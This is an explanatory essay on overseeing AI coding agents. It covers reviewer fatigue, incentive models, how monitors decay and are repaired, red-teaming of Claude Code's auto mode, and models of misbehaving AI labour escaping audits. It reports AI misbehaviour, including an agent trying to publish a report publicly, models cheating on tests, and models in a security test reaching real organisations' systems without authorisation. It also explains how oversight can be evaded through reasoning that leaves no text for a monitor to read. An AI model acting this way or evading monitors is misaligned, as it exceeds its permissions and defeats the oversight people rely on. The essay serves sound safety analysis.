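The testers had none of their own work at stake, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. We don't know which effect was larger.

With 1,053 testers, the average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11.5% to 15.7%. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether one tester in seven reads every prompt or everyone reads about one prompt in seven. A company could find careful people and give them the job only in the first case.

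The 17% and 5% figures also come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If fast clickers were more likely to get past 50 prompts, some of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects who they were rather than how long they had been working.

Even so, the human catch rate is so low that these doubts would have to be very large to change the main conclusion. If developers working on their own code caught clearly dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate, they would still miss 59% of them. The study is strong evidence that routine approval is a poor safeguard, but less certain evidence of how much better auto mode is. It doesn't measure how well a careful reviewer can do, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

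### How users avoid being asked

Data from real use fit the experiment. Users now approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93%. As with any fall in interventions, this could be because the agent has improved or because users have become less careful.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so the same people can say no. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and concern what the user wants. Users also find something to object to much more often in plans, and the prevalence research suggests this should keep them looking. But a user may reject a plan just because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% rejection rate does not show that users would spot a dangerous step in a plan.

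Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow one harmless tool, but others allow any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. Anthropic's figures for these two kinds of broad rule are 5% and 43%, respectively. At some point, 62% of users have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

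These choices make approval rates harder to interpret, because those rates cover only the prompts that still appear. A user who allows every Python program approves thousands of future actions with one decision, and none of those actions will be counted as an approval.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The sessions were real work, but users chose their own mode and may have used each for different tasks. A model graded the severity of the harm. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so it does not show how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.

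### Why better AI makes attention dearer

The explanations so far have been psychological, but even a reviewer with perfect concentration might stop checking, because checking rarely finds an error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises an argument by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon that as errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people looking for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

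Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, give the argument a general mathematical form. Suppose an AI system is wrong with probability p. A reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches an error with probability q(e) and bears a cost c(e). The employer can't see the effort, so it pays R for each correct result. The reviewer's expected gain is

R × (1 − p(1 − q(e))) − c(e)

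Effort increases the reviewer's pay only when the AI system has made an error. The reviewer therefore stops where the extra pay from a little more effort equals its extra cost:

R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

In Yin and colleagues' simplest example, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, so the reviewer chooses e = R × p. For the reviewer to catch half of the errors, the employer must pay 5 per correct result when the AI system errs 10% of the time, 50 when it errs 1% of the time and 500 when it errs 0.1% of the time. The effort costs the reviewer only 0.125 in every case. Almost all of the payment is for results that the AI system would have got right anyway.

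Yin and colleagues proved that under any such linear scheme the payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. More elaborate schemes may cost less, but a payment that depends only on accuracy still rises without limit as p approaches zero, including in schemes that check a random sample of the results.

Their solution is to deliberately make the AI system wrong in a small share of cases and pay reviewers a bonus for catching those errors. If 5% of cases contain a planted error and the bonus is 10, the reviewer in the example again catches half of the errors. The bonuses cost an average of 0.25 per case, however accurate the AI system is. The method works only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real ones. Planted errors may also teach reviewers to find only the kinds of error the organisers thought of. In Wolfe's experiments, adding frequent targets of one kind did not help people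 find the rare ones.

The model assumes that reviewers do only as much as their pay rewards and that pay cannot fall below zero. Professional pride or the threat of dismissal could sustain more effort. But Mackworth's radar operators had strong reasons to try and their attention still faded, so money can't solve the whole problem. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that bonuses that changed with the circumstances improved the joint performance of people and AI, but also increased mental load, and people completed fewer tasks.

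A similar calculation applies to an unpaid user who oversees their own agent. If reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and one prompt in 10,000 is dangerous, the user spends about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command. Skipping the prompts is a sensible gamble if the user would lose less than 28 hours of work to such a command, but it may be a bad one for the user's employer or customers, who could lose far more.

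Bastani and Cachon point out that a manager facing these costs may delay adopting better AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. They see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others. People can then concentrate on the tasks it does badly, where errors are common enough to make checking worthwhile.

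### Three months of reading conversations

Most of the classic experiments lasted a few hours, but *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors at a German university for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant on a statistics course. The assistant had 2,493 interactions with 159 students. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved.

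The amount of work was manageable, but the tutors found it dull. In a workshop after six weeks, six of the eight described it as repetitive, and after twelve weeks all eight did. One eventually didn't want "to read it anymore". Nearly all were unsure whether their comments had any effect. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them influence the assistant, so they changed its behaviour only once, in week nine.

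The tutors also had no agreed standard for good behaviour. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and as acceptable in another. This hurts measurement as well as morale, because nobody can calculate a catch rate without first deciding what counts as an error.

In week nine, Faas and colleagues added features to the tutors' software. Tutors liked a filter that let them choose which conversations to read, and a page for sharing interesting ones gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, and Faas and colleagues think interface design cannot solve that problem. The filter could also lead tutors to miss the worst mistakes, which aren't necessarily in the most interesting conversations.

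The study covered only eight tutors and about three weeks of the new software, which is too small and short to show how common these experiences are. It also measured how the tutors felt about the work, not how many errors they caught. Its main value is showing that people can lose interest in oversight even when they have plenty of time for it.

### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to treat the needs of overseers as seriously as the abilities of agents, and propose six groups of remedies:

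- deliberate friction, such as having users record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation
- fewer and better decisions, with related actions grouped for review and approval reserved for those that need judgement
- monitoring of the reviewers, through planted errors or by tracking whether they spend longer on complex cases
- training, including regular practice at doing the work without AI
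- breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks
- roles in which reviewers have the right expertise, gain nothing from approving and have no output targets that discourage scrutiny

Breaks have the best experimental support, since they fully restored the performance of Mackworth's observers. The case for friction is more mixed. Forcing people to slow down did not help them find rare targets in Wolfe's experiments, so delaying the "approve" button may achieve little. Asking users for a judgement first is more promising because they have to think about the case to give one. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI.

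They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may learn to score well without checking carefully. For example, a reviewer who knows the company tracks review times can leave a prompt open while doing something else.

In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results. This is compatible with the call for friction if the friction applies to approving rather than inspecting. For example, a prompt could show exactly which files a command would delete, then ask the user to confirm the number of files.

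His colleague Moehring suggests automating the cases in which the AI is highly confident and giving people the harder ones. Auto mode is similar, although it shifts some of the human work to maintaining the monitor. It also gives people less routine practice, which was Bainbridge's original worry. Another colleague, Tambe, suggests occasionally taking the AI away to keep people's skills sharp.

One objection to the programme is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Claude Code users' behaviour gives some support to both sides. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, which looks like a useful adaptation, but more and more users are also writing rules that remove the approval prompts.

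Mitchell and colleagues also warn that inattentive approval could make the agents worse. If developers train a model on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, the model will learn to produce confident, skimmable plans, which would be harder to review properly. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possible feedback loop and do not show that it has happened.

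### The record of a regime that has stopped checking

Suppose a developer answers 100 approval prompts a day, and one in 10,000 is for a dangerous command. Over 100 working days, a careful developer refuses 300 harmless but unwanted commands and the one dangerous command, for an approval rate of 96.99%. A developer who has stopped looking for danger refuses the same 300 but approves the dangerous command, for a rate of 97.00%. These rates are too close to tell the two developers apart, and both logs contain a human decision for every action. Faas and colleagues, drawing on work by Baum and Laux, write that a gate people pass as a matter of routine provides no oversight.

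Accident records are no more informative at first. In a month of 20 working days, the chance that no dangerous command arrives is 82%, in which case neither developer has anything to catch. In such a month, the catch rate could fall from 90% to 13.6%, the rate for Anthropic's testers, without affecting approvals, waiting times or accidents.

The difference would show if a new version of the agent produced dangerous commands ten times as often. Of the ten produced over the next 100 working days, a developer who catches 90% would let one through, and a developer who catches 13.6% would let through about nine. The second developer might not become more alert as the danger increased. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people who first learn a task when signals are rare continue to detect fewer of them even after signals become common.

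## Automated monitors and the repairs they need

Fatigue does not affect a monitor. In the comparison with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked the same share of dangerous commands late in a session as early on. But a monitor can go out of date as the agent it checks gains new abilities and people find new uses for the agent. Someone then has to write new rules, adjust thresholds, collect fresh examples or retrain the monitor. Replacing a reviewer with a monitor therefore shifts much of the human work from making individual decisions to maintaining the monitor.

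### What upkeep involves

Anthropic lists several recent additions to auto mode. The monitor now has rules about which kinds of sensitive data may go where, and it checks whether code is being uploaded to a public or private destination. Before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor receives a summary of what would be lost. Anthropic also created a category of actions that the monitor should never approve, and customers can add their own rules to it. For each addition, someone had to notice the gap, choose a rule and test it.

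Some upkeep requires judgement as well as bug fixes. In *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, describes design questions that came up during its two-week search for weaknesses in auto mode. One was whether a monitor should step in when an agent writes a risky change, or only when the agent is about to run or publish it. Another was what counts as a user's permission when a task runs for days. The right answers depend on how people use the agent, so they can change even if the agent doesn't. For example, the driverless-car company Nuro uses auto mode for research agents that work overnight, when nobody is there to clarify what they are allowed to do.

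Staff also have to check the monitor itself. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, built a monitor to detect models cheating on tests. They report that they revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much it missed by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. They still treat its counts as lower bounds.

Other monitors read records of an agent's work afterwards and flag anything suspicious for human review. According to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, reviewers at AI companies then judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. Their workload grows with the agents' activity. If agents take a million harmless actions a day and the monitor flags 0.4% of them, reviewers receive 4,000 false alarms. At two minutes each, these take 133 hours a day, which is full-time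 work for about 17 people.

Auto mode also moves upkeep from many people to a few. Garner Health, a US company, gave it to all 550 of its employees and no longer relies on hand-maintained lists of permitted commands. One repair at Anthropic protects every user, but a gap in the monitor also affects every user until Anthropic finds it, and people who no longer read commands are less likely to report one. Customers can't see how much work the monitor's maintainers do, so they may not know how much they depend on that work.

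### How coverage decays

A monitor's coverage, C, is the share of the kinds of failure now occurring that it can recognise. A simple model of how coverage changes is

C′ = r(1 − C) − dC

where C′ is the change in coverage per week. The repair rate r is the share of the gaps that staff close each week, and the decay rate d is the share of existing coverage that goes out of date. Decay can mean that new kinds of failure replace old ones, or that the total number of kinds grows while the monitor still recognises the same ones. Both lead to the same equation.

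Repair and decay balance when

C = r/(r + d)

The table compares two agents, one that changes quickly and one that changes slowly. Each has 200 kinds of failure at any time.

| | Fast-changing agent | Slow-changing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate per week | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Decay rate per week | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Settled coverage | 75% | 75% |
| Kinds of failure repaired each week | 15 | 1.5 |
| Coverage after three weeks without repair | 56% | 73% |
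| Time for coverage to halve without repair | 7 weeks | 69 weeks |
| Time to regain half the lost ground once repair resumes | 1.7 weeks | 17 weeks |

Both monitors have the same coverage while their staff are at work, but the monitor for the fast-changing agent needs ten times as many repairs. If its maintainers take three weeks off, the share of kinds it misses rises from 25% to 44%, which raises harm by more than three-quarters if all kinds are equally common and harmful. The same break barely affects the monitor for the slow-changing agent. A company that has measured only its monitor's current coverage would not know which of these situations it is in.

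Running old copies of the monitor on current failures gives an estimate of its decay rate, and repairs can continue during the test. A four-week-old copy would recognise 50% of the fast-changing agent's failures and 72% of the slow-changing agent's. The estimated decay rate is probably too low, because the test can include only failures that someone has found.

The model assumes that staff always close the same share of the gaps, so they make more repairs when there are more gaps. A real team may have a limit on how many repairs it can make. Suppose the fast-changing agent's decay rate doubles to 0.2. The formula gives a coverage of 60%, but sustaining that would take 24 repairs a week. If the team can make only 15, coverage settles at 37.5%.

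Coverage also counts kinds of failure rather than individual dangerous actions. A monitor that recognises 75% of kinds might catch 95% of dangerous actions if the kinds it misses are rare, but those rare kinds may still include the worst ones.

A monitor that recognises many kinds of failure is still no help where it isn't running. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that AI developers use internally. They use "coverage" to mean that monitors run everywhere a developer uses such agents, and this is the first of six claims they want independent evaluators to test. The two kinds of coverage multiply. If failures are spread evenly, a monitor that recognises 75% of kinds of failure and runs on 90% of the agents' work covers about 68% of failures.

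### Testing whether a repair generalises

Suppose a monitor fails to stop an agent from deleting a table of customer records. The monitor's maintainers could add a rule that protects that table, or one that protects all live customer data. Either rule would prevent a repeat of the mistake and would count as one repair in a log. But the narrow rule doesn't protect other tables, so it hardly raises coverage.

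If half of all repairs are this narrow, the effective repair rate is half what it appears to be. For the fast-changing agent, it falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and coverage settles at 60% instead of 75%. Evaluators can detect narrow repairs by testing the repaired monitor on held-out cases, which the people making the repairs never saw. If the monitor improves only on the cases they did see, the repairs fixed those examples without fixing the broader kinds of failure.

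Apollo Research and Anthropic tested auto mode this way. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic recommendations and a set of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected. Apollo then tested the repaired monitor on a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. Anthropic reports that the repaired monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

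The 2% matters more than it seems to because the monitor was already catching most attacks. If it originally missed 12 attacks in every 100, catching half of those would gain six, but missing 2% of the 88 it used to catch would lose almost two, cancelling nearly a third of the improvement. A company that retested only the earlier misses would not notice the new ones.

The held-out result is good evidence that the repairs generalised. The overall fall from 12% to 7% is weaker evidence because it includes attacks that Anthropic had seen. But Apollo made both sets of attacks, so the test shows only that the repairs worked on other attacks Apollo had thought of. They may work less well on kinds of failure nobody has imagined. Anthropic also warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its agent would do unprompted, so the 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

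The announcement doesn't cover how the repairs affected false alarms. A full retest would also measure false alarms, using harmless actions the maintainers hadn't seen.

A held-out test also has to be hard enough to show whether the monitor makes a difference. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in outside content could take over an agent. None of its attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the test could show almost no improvement from the monitor.

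Test cases go out of date just as monitors do, and they stop being held out once maintainers have learned from them. Apollo Research expects to repeat its campaigns periodically, when a developer releases a new version of a monitor or when the risk from the underlying models rises. How often campaigns are needed depends on the decay rate. If all repairs happened in a campaign every 13 weeks, and each campaign closed half of the gaps, the slow-changing agent's coverage would fall from 89% after each campaign to 78% before the next. The fast-changing agent's coverage would fall from 58% to 16% over the same period.

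### When the monitor hands control back

Auto mode still relies on people for some decisions. When the monitor blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public site. The monitor blocked this and asked the user what to do. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action.

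False alarms alone should rarely trigger a return to manual approval. If the monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as an earlier version did, 20 false blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. A return therefore suggests that the agent keeps trying things it shouldn't, or that the monitor is misclassifying an unfamiliar kind of work. If false alarms rose to 4% on a new kind of task, control would return to the user after about 500 actions.

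A rising number of handbacks is a useful sign that a monitor may need repair. A falling number is ambiguous, because a monitor that misses dangerous actions doesn't block them and so hands back control less often. Block counts are ambiguous too. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10% of sessions include at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the monitor is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure alone doesn't show whether the blocks were right or how many there should have been.

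The handback also gives the user control of a session that has already gone wrong repeatedly. Users of auto mode get little practice at judging commands, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous one even though they saw prompts constantly. But a prompt that appears after three blocks is unusual and may get more attention than a routine one. Anthropic has not published how well users judge commands after a handback, so the handback may not be safer than the monitor it replaces.

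### When AI systems do the upkeep

If AI systems do more of the work of building AI, they will also build and repair more of the monitors. In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a mathematical model of what might happen then. It divides the AI labour used to develop new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour is work that thorough later audits would flag as misbehaviour, and it tends to produce successors that misbehave too.

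Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative successors by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage and estimates at about 6%. Monitoring and repair hold the uncooperative pool back. The model keeps track of them with three stocks: misbehaviour that people or AI systems have observed and fixed (s), misbehaviour they have observed but not fixed (b), and misbehaviour nobody has observed (e). From these it calculates

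observed share = (s + b)/(s + b + e)

fixed share = s/(s + b + e)

Only the fixed share reduces uncooperative work. EleutherAI's central estimates put the observed share at 50% today, which implies a fixed share of about 28%.

The model measures time by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. It also counts each stock relative to the total amount of AI labour, so that

b′ = new observations − ρb − b

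s′ = ρb − s

e′ = new unobserved failures − e

where ρ is the rate at which observed problems are fixed. The last term in each line is dilution: when AI labour doubles, the same stock of fixes covers half as much of it. Dilution alone would not change the observed share, because it shrinks all three stocks equally. But new automation brings new unobserved failures whether or not anyone is monitoring it, while the other two stocks need continual work to replenish them.

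If monitoring and repair stopped, and we ignore deliberate evasion, the observed share would fall from 50% to about 33% after one doubling of AI labour and to 20% after two. EleutherAI's central estimate is that AI labour doubles every five months, and at that rate the observed share would halve in about eight months. This is slower than for the fast-changing agent in the simple model but faster than for the slow-changing one.

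With the central estimates and no change in policy, uncooperative work grows from 5% of AI labour to about 25% and stays there. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it says this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Solving the equations for the final state shows that audits would observe only about 34% of the uncooperative work, so they would find misbehaviour in about 8% of AI work when the true figure was 25%.

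Any one of four changes would bring the uncooperative share below 10%:

| Change | Size needed |
|---|---|
| Less leakage | About half the central estimate |
| Uncooperative work spreads less effectively | About 30% less effectively than cooperative work |
| More monitoring | About three times as much |
| Faster fixing of observed problems | About six times as fast |

EleutherAI treats leakage and spread mostly as facts about the world that might turn out better than expected, and monitoring and fixing as things developers can invest in. The potential benefit of fixing is more limited because nobody can fix a problem before observing it. At the central rate, 56% of observed problems are fixed. Fixing them six times as fast raises this to 88%, but even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8%.

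In the model, human labour stays constant while AI labour grows, so the human contribution to monitoring becomes negligible, and changes that affect only human labour do not alter the final result. A monitor that depends on human maintainers today might therefore come to depend mainly on AI maintainers, some of whose work is uncooperative.

EleutherAI also tested whether observed misbehaviour would predict the outcome. It ran the model with many combinations of plausible values, and 35% of runs ended well, with the uncooperative share staying below 10%. Among runs in which observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI labour matched human labour, 60% ended well, compared with 29% of the others. The observed rate therefore helps predict the outcome, but EleutherAI concludes that a clean record can never guarantee safety, because every good run had a bad counterpart whose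 observed rate stayed within two percentage points of its own indefinitely.

### How far to trust the 25%

The figure of 25% depends on several numbers that EleutherAI says have only weak support. These include how well uncooperative work spreads, how much easier it is to evade a monitor than to improve one, and the current observed share, which EleutherAI thinks could be anywhere from 30% to 90%. The model also assumes that all of today's misbehaviour tends to reproduce itself in later systems. EleutherAI says this isn't true now but expects it to become more so. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads this way, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

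Other simplifications affect the result in ways that are harder to judge. The model holds leakage and the rate of fixing constant, although better technology or harder tasks could change both. It assumes that monitors never flag cooperative work by mistake, so it can't be used to estimate how many false alarms tripling the monitoring would cause. It also assumes that no one responds to rising misbehaviour by shifting resources to safety. EleutherAI also says that the model becomes unreliable when the uncooperative share is large, because a large pool might actively fight back. The model is best used to see which quantities matter, not to make forecasts.

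Some evidence supports its prediction that, if audits keep improving, a newer audit should find more misbehaviour in an old model than the original audit did. EleutherAI found this pattern in Anthropic's published results when it followed the same models through successive versions of an auditing tool. The increase suggests that the earlier audits missed some misbehaviour. But the AI models that did the grading also changed, so some of the increase may come from stricter grading.

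EleutherAI recommends saving old models, audits and examples of development work so that researchers can test models and audits of different ages against each other. If newer audits eventually stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, researchers can estimate its true rate of misbehaviour and how much the original audit missed. These estimates would come late, perhaps after developers had replaced the model, but they would help to show how quickly audit coverage decays.

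### Properties that may not last

How much a monitor catches depends heavily on what it has access to. EleutherAI's range for the observed share is based partly on experiments in which monitors caught about 30% to 90% of hidden side tasks, depending on factors such as whether they could read the agent's reasoning. Suppose monitoring could sustain an observed share of only 30%, rather than 50%, even if all AI labour were cooperative. With the other central estimates unchanged, the equations would then have no stable state at 25%, and uncooperative work would grow until it made up nearly all AI labour.

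Today's models often write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Dou, Wei and colleagues found that, in practical settings, monitoring this text worked better than monitoring actions alone. They also warn that monitoring it may become less useful if developers change how they train models or make them larger.

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) examined this problem more broadly for the UK institute in *Loss of Oversight*, using published research and interviews with 25 experts. They concluded that current oversight relies on properties of today's models that may not last. These include written reasoning, a limited ability to recognise and game tests, and internal workings that people can partly interpret. They identified more than 20 ways oversight could degrade, and judged that newer methods are not yet mature enough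 to compensate.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that current oversight methods still largely work, but that developers do not routinely track many of the properties those methods need, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. For example, a team might keep adding rules to a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning while that reasoning becomes less informative.

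The institute has since tracked some of these properties when testing new models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many are weakening, some faster than they expected. One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down its working. Earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong student up to about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results.

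This shows that a model can now do much harder thinking without leaving any text for a monitor to read. It doesn't show that the model was hiding anything, and mathematics problems differ from an agent's everyday tasks. But if models did more of their reasoning without writing it down, rules for reading text could not help a monitor catch it.

The simple coverage model can include such gaps. If a share u of the kinds of failure leaves no trace that the monitor can use, coverage settles at

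C = (1 − u) × r/(r + d)

If u rises from zero to 40%, coverage falls from 75% to 45% for both example agents. Even instant repair could not raise it above 60%. To raise coverage beyond that, maintainers would have to either preserve the property they were losing or give the monitor something else to observe.

How serious this is depends on two questions on which the experts disagreed. The first is whether developers will replace written reasoning with reasoning inside the model's internal state. The second is whether monitoring the model's actions, together with measures such as blocking or reversing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. If so, the loss of written reasoning would matter less. Taylor and colleagues regard monitoring actions as a baseline that works when harmful actions are obvious but is not sufficient on its own.

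They recommend that developers track the properties that oversight relies on and report any changes. Dou and colleagues at OpenAI have proposed a set of tests and a measure for tracking how informative a model's reasoning is. Their tests detected simple models that researchers had trained to obscure their reasoning, though subtler changes may be harder to detect. Developers would need to repeat such tests for each new model, because a monitor that worked well on the old model may get less information from the new one's reasoning, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

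## Lapses in oversight that raise no alarm

Out-of-date monitors and tired reviewers still catch some dangerous actions. A monitor that has crashed, or that nobody ever connected, catches none, but its overseers see no alerts, just as they would on a day when nothing went wrong. They may conclude that nothing is wrong while the AI is running unmonitored.

How much an absence of alarms tells them depends on how often the monitor normally raises one. If alarms arrive at random at an average rate of r per day, a working monitor stays silent for t days with probability

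e^(−rt)

A monitor that checks 10,000 harmless actions a day and wrongly blocks 0.4% of them produces about 40 false alarms a day. If it is silent for a whole day, it has almost certainly failed. A monitor for something rarer might average one alarm a month, and would have a 79% chance of a silent week even when working perfectly. If its overseers thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance it was broken, a silent week should raise their estimate only to about 1.3%. False alarms waste time, but they show that a monitor is running, so a company that eliminates them needs another way to check that it is.

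### How exposure grows with time

The number of dangerous events that go unchecked during a lapse is

exposure = rate of dangerous events × length of the lapse

Suppose an agent attempts two dangerous actions a day, and its monitor crashes on a Friday evening. Five dangerous actions go unchecked if someone notices the crash two and a half days later, and 180 if nobody notices for 90 days. Restarting the monitor may take ten minutes in either case, so nearly all the unchecked actions happen before anyone notices the crash.

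Regular checks limit that time. If the monitor can fail at any moment, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval between checks, on average. A monitor that fails twice a year leaves the agent unwatched for about seven days a year with weekly checks, and for about one hour a year with hourly checks. The example agent would then take 14 unchecked dangerous actions a year with weekly checks, and one every 12 years with hourly checks.

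The formula treats the rate of dangerous events as constant, but in some systems the rate rises during the lapse because nobody is correcting the early problems that lead to later ones.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had lost its alarms without knowing it. Control-room operators cannot watch every reading from a power grid at once, so they rely on alarm software to alert them when a line disconnects or a voltage leaves its safe range. The times below come from the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

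| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators knew |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrived, and the alarm software stalled soon afterwards | Nothing warned them of the failure |
| 14:27 | A high-voltage line disconnected and reconnected | They got no alarm, but a neighbouring utility called about it at 14:32 |
| 14:41 and 14:54 | The main alarm server failed, then its backup | Automatic pages went to computer support staff, who did not tell them |
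| 15:05 | A first major line failed and stayed out of service | No alarm |
| 15:08 | Support staff restarted the main server, but the alarms stayed frozen | Support staff did not ask them whether the alarms were working |
| 15:19 | The neighbouring utility called again about the 14:27 event | An operator replied that they had no alarms and so saw no problem |
| 15:32 | A second major line failed | No alarm |
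| 15:41 | A third major line failed | No alarm |
| 15:42 | An operator told support staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers" | The first clear evidence that anyone in the control room recognised the fault |

One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later.

The rest of the computer system kept collecting accurate readings for most of this time. Operators who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly. The paper charts in the control room were another clue. They kept scrolling while the servers were down, but the pens drew flat lines, and there is no sign that anyone noticed.

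The phone calls were the best clue that the alarms were broken. The 14:27 event should have triggered an alarm at FirstEnergy, so a reliable report of it was evidence that the alarms had failed. The operator instead used the lack of alarms to dismiss the report. This dismissal also affected the neighbouring utility, which decided a minute after the 15:19 call to treat some of its own correct readings as a "fluke".

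The lapse lasted 88 minutes. No major line stayed out of service during the first 51 minutes, but three failed in the next 36 after touching overgrown trees. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, which heated up and sagged lower. The average failure rate over the whole period would therefore understate the danger of the last half hour.

After the first line failed at 15:05, industry rules required FirstEnergy to reduce the load on its other lines within 30 minutes so that one more failure would not overload them. The second line failed 26 minutes after the first, and an operator recognised the computer problem only after the deadline had passed.

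Even with working alarms, the trees would have been untrimmed and the blackout might still have happened. The investigators' simulations suggest that cutting off 500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 might not have saved the third line, but would have saved the next one, whose failure soon after 16:00 set off the wider collapse. But the operators would have had to understand the danger and be willing to cut off customers, and FirstEnergy had not analysed what further failures would do to its grid that afternoon.

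The regional grid coordinator, the Midwest ISO, should have provided a second check. It received signals that FirstEnergy's circuit breakers had opened, but its staff missed them, partly because they had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. Its software for estimating the state of the grid also did not work properly until 16:04.

NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body that sets grid standards, attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. The evidence supports this. The alarm software had failed before, and FirstEnergy could have set up its system to announce such failures but had not. Discovering the fault late also made it harder to repair. At 15:42 support staff and operators discussed a full restart, which later proved to be the only fix. They decided against it because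 the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart.

### Tests that nobody was watching

The usual monitoring can also be absent from the start, rather than break as FirstEnergy's did. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which models tried to break into simulated computer systems so that Anthropic could measure how dangerous they might be. The models ran without the filters and monitoring that accompany Anthropic's released products, because these would have interfered with the measurement. That is reasonable if the test environment is sealed off. But after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, some of the environments were connected to the internet, and models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

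Anthropic found the problem by reviewing its records, not through an alarm. It started the review on 23 July, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. The earliest had happened in April, at least 12 weeks before. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything either, which suggests that a company can't rely on complaints from victims to reveal a lapse.

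That review covered 141,006 test runs but was incomplete. In a fuller assessment on 9 September, Anthropic explained that it had used an AI agent to search for relevant records, and that the search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found these tests in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The tests included a fourth incident, from January, so the lapse had begun at least two months earlier than Anthropic first reported.

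Checking a sample of the records would probably not have revealed the problem sooner. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance.

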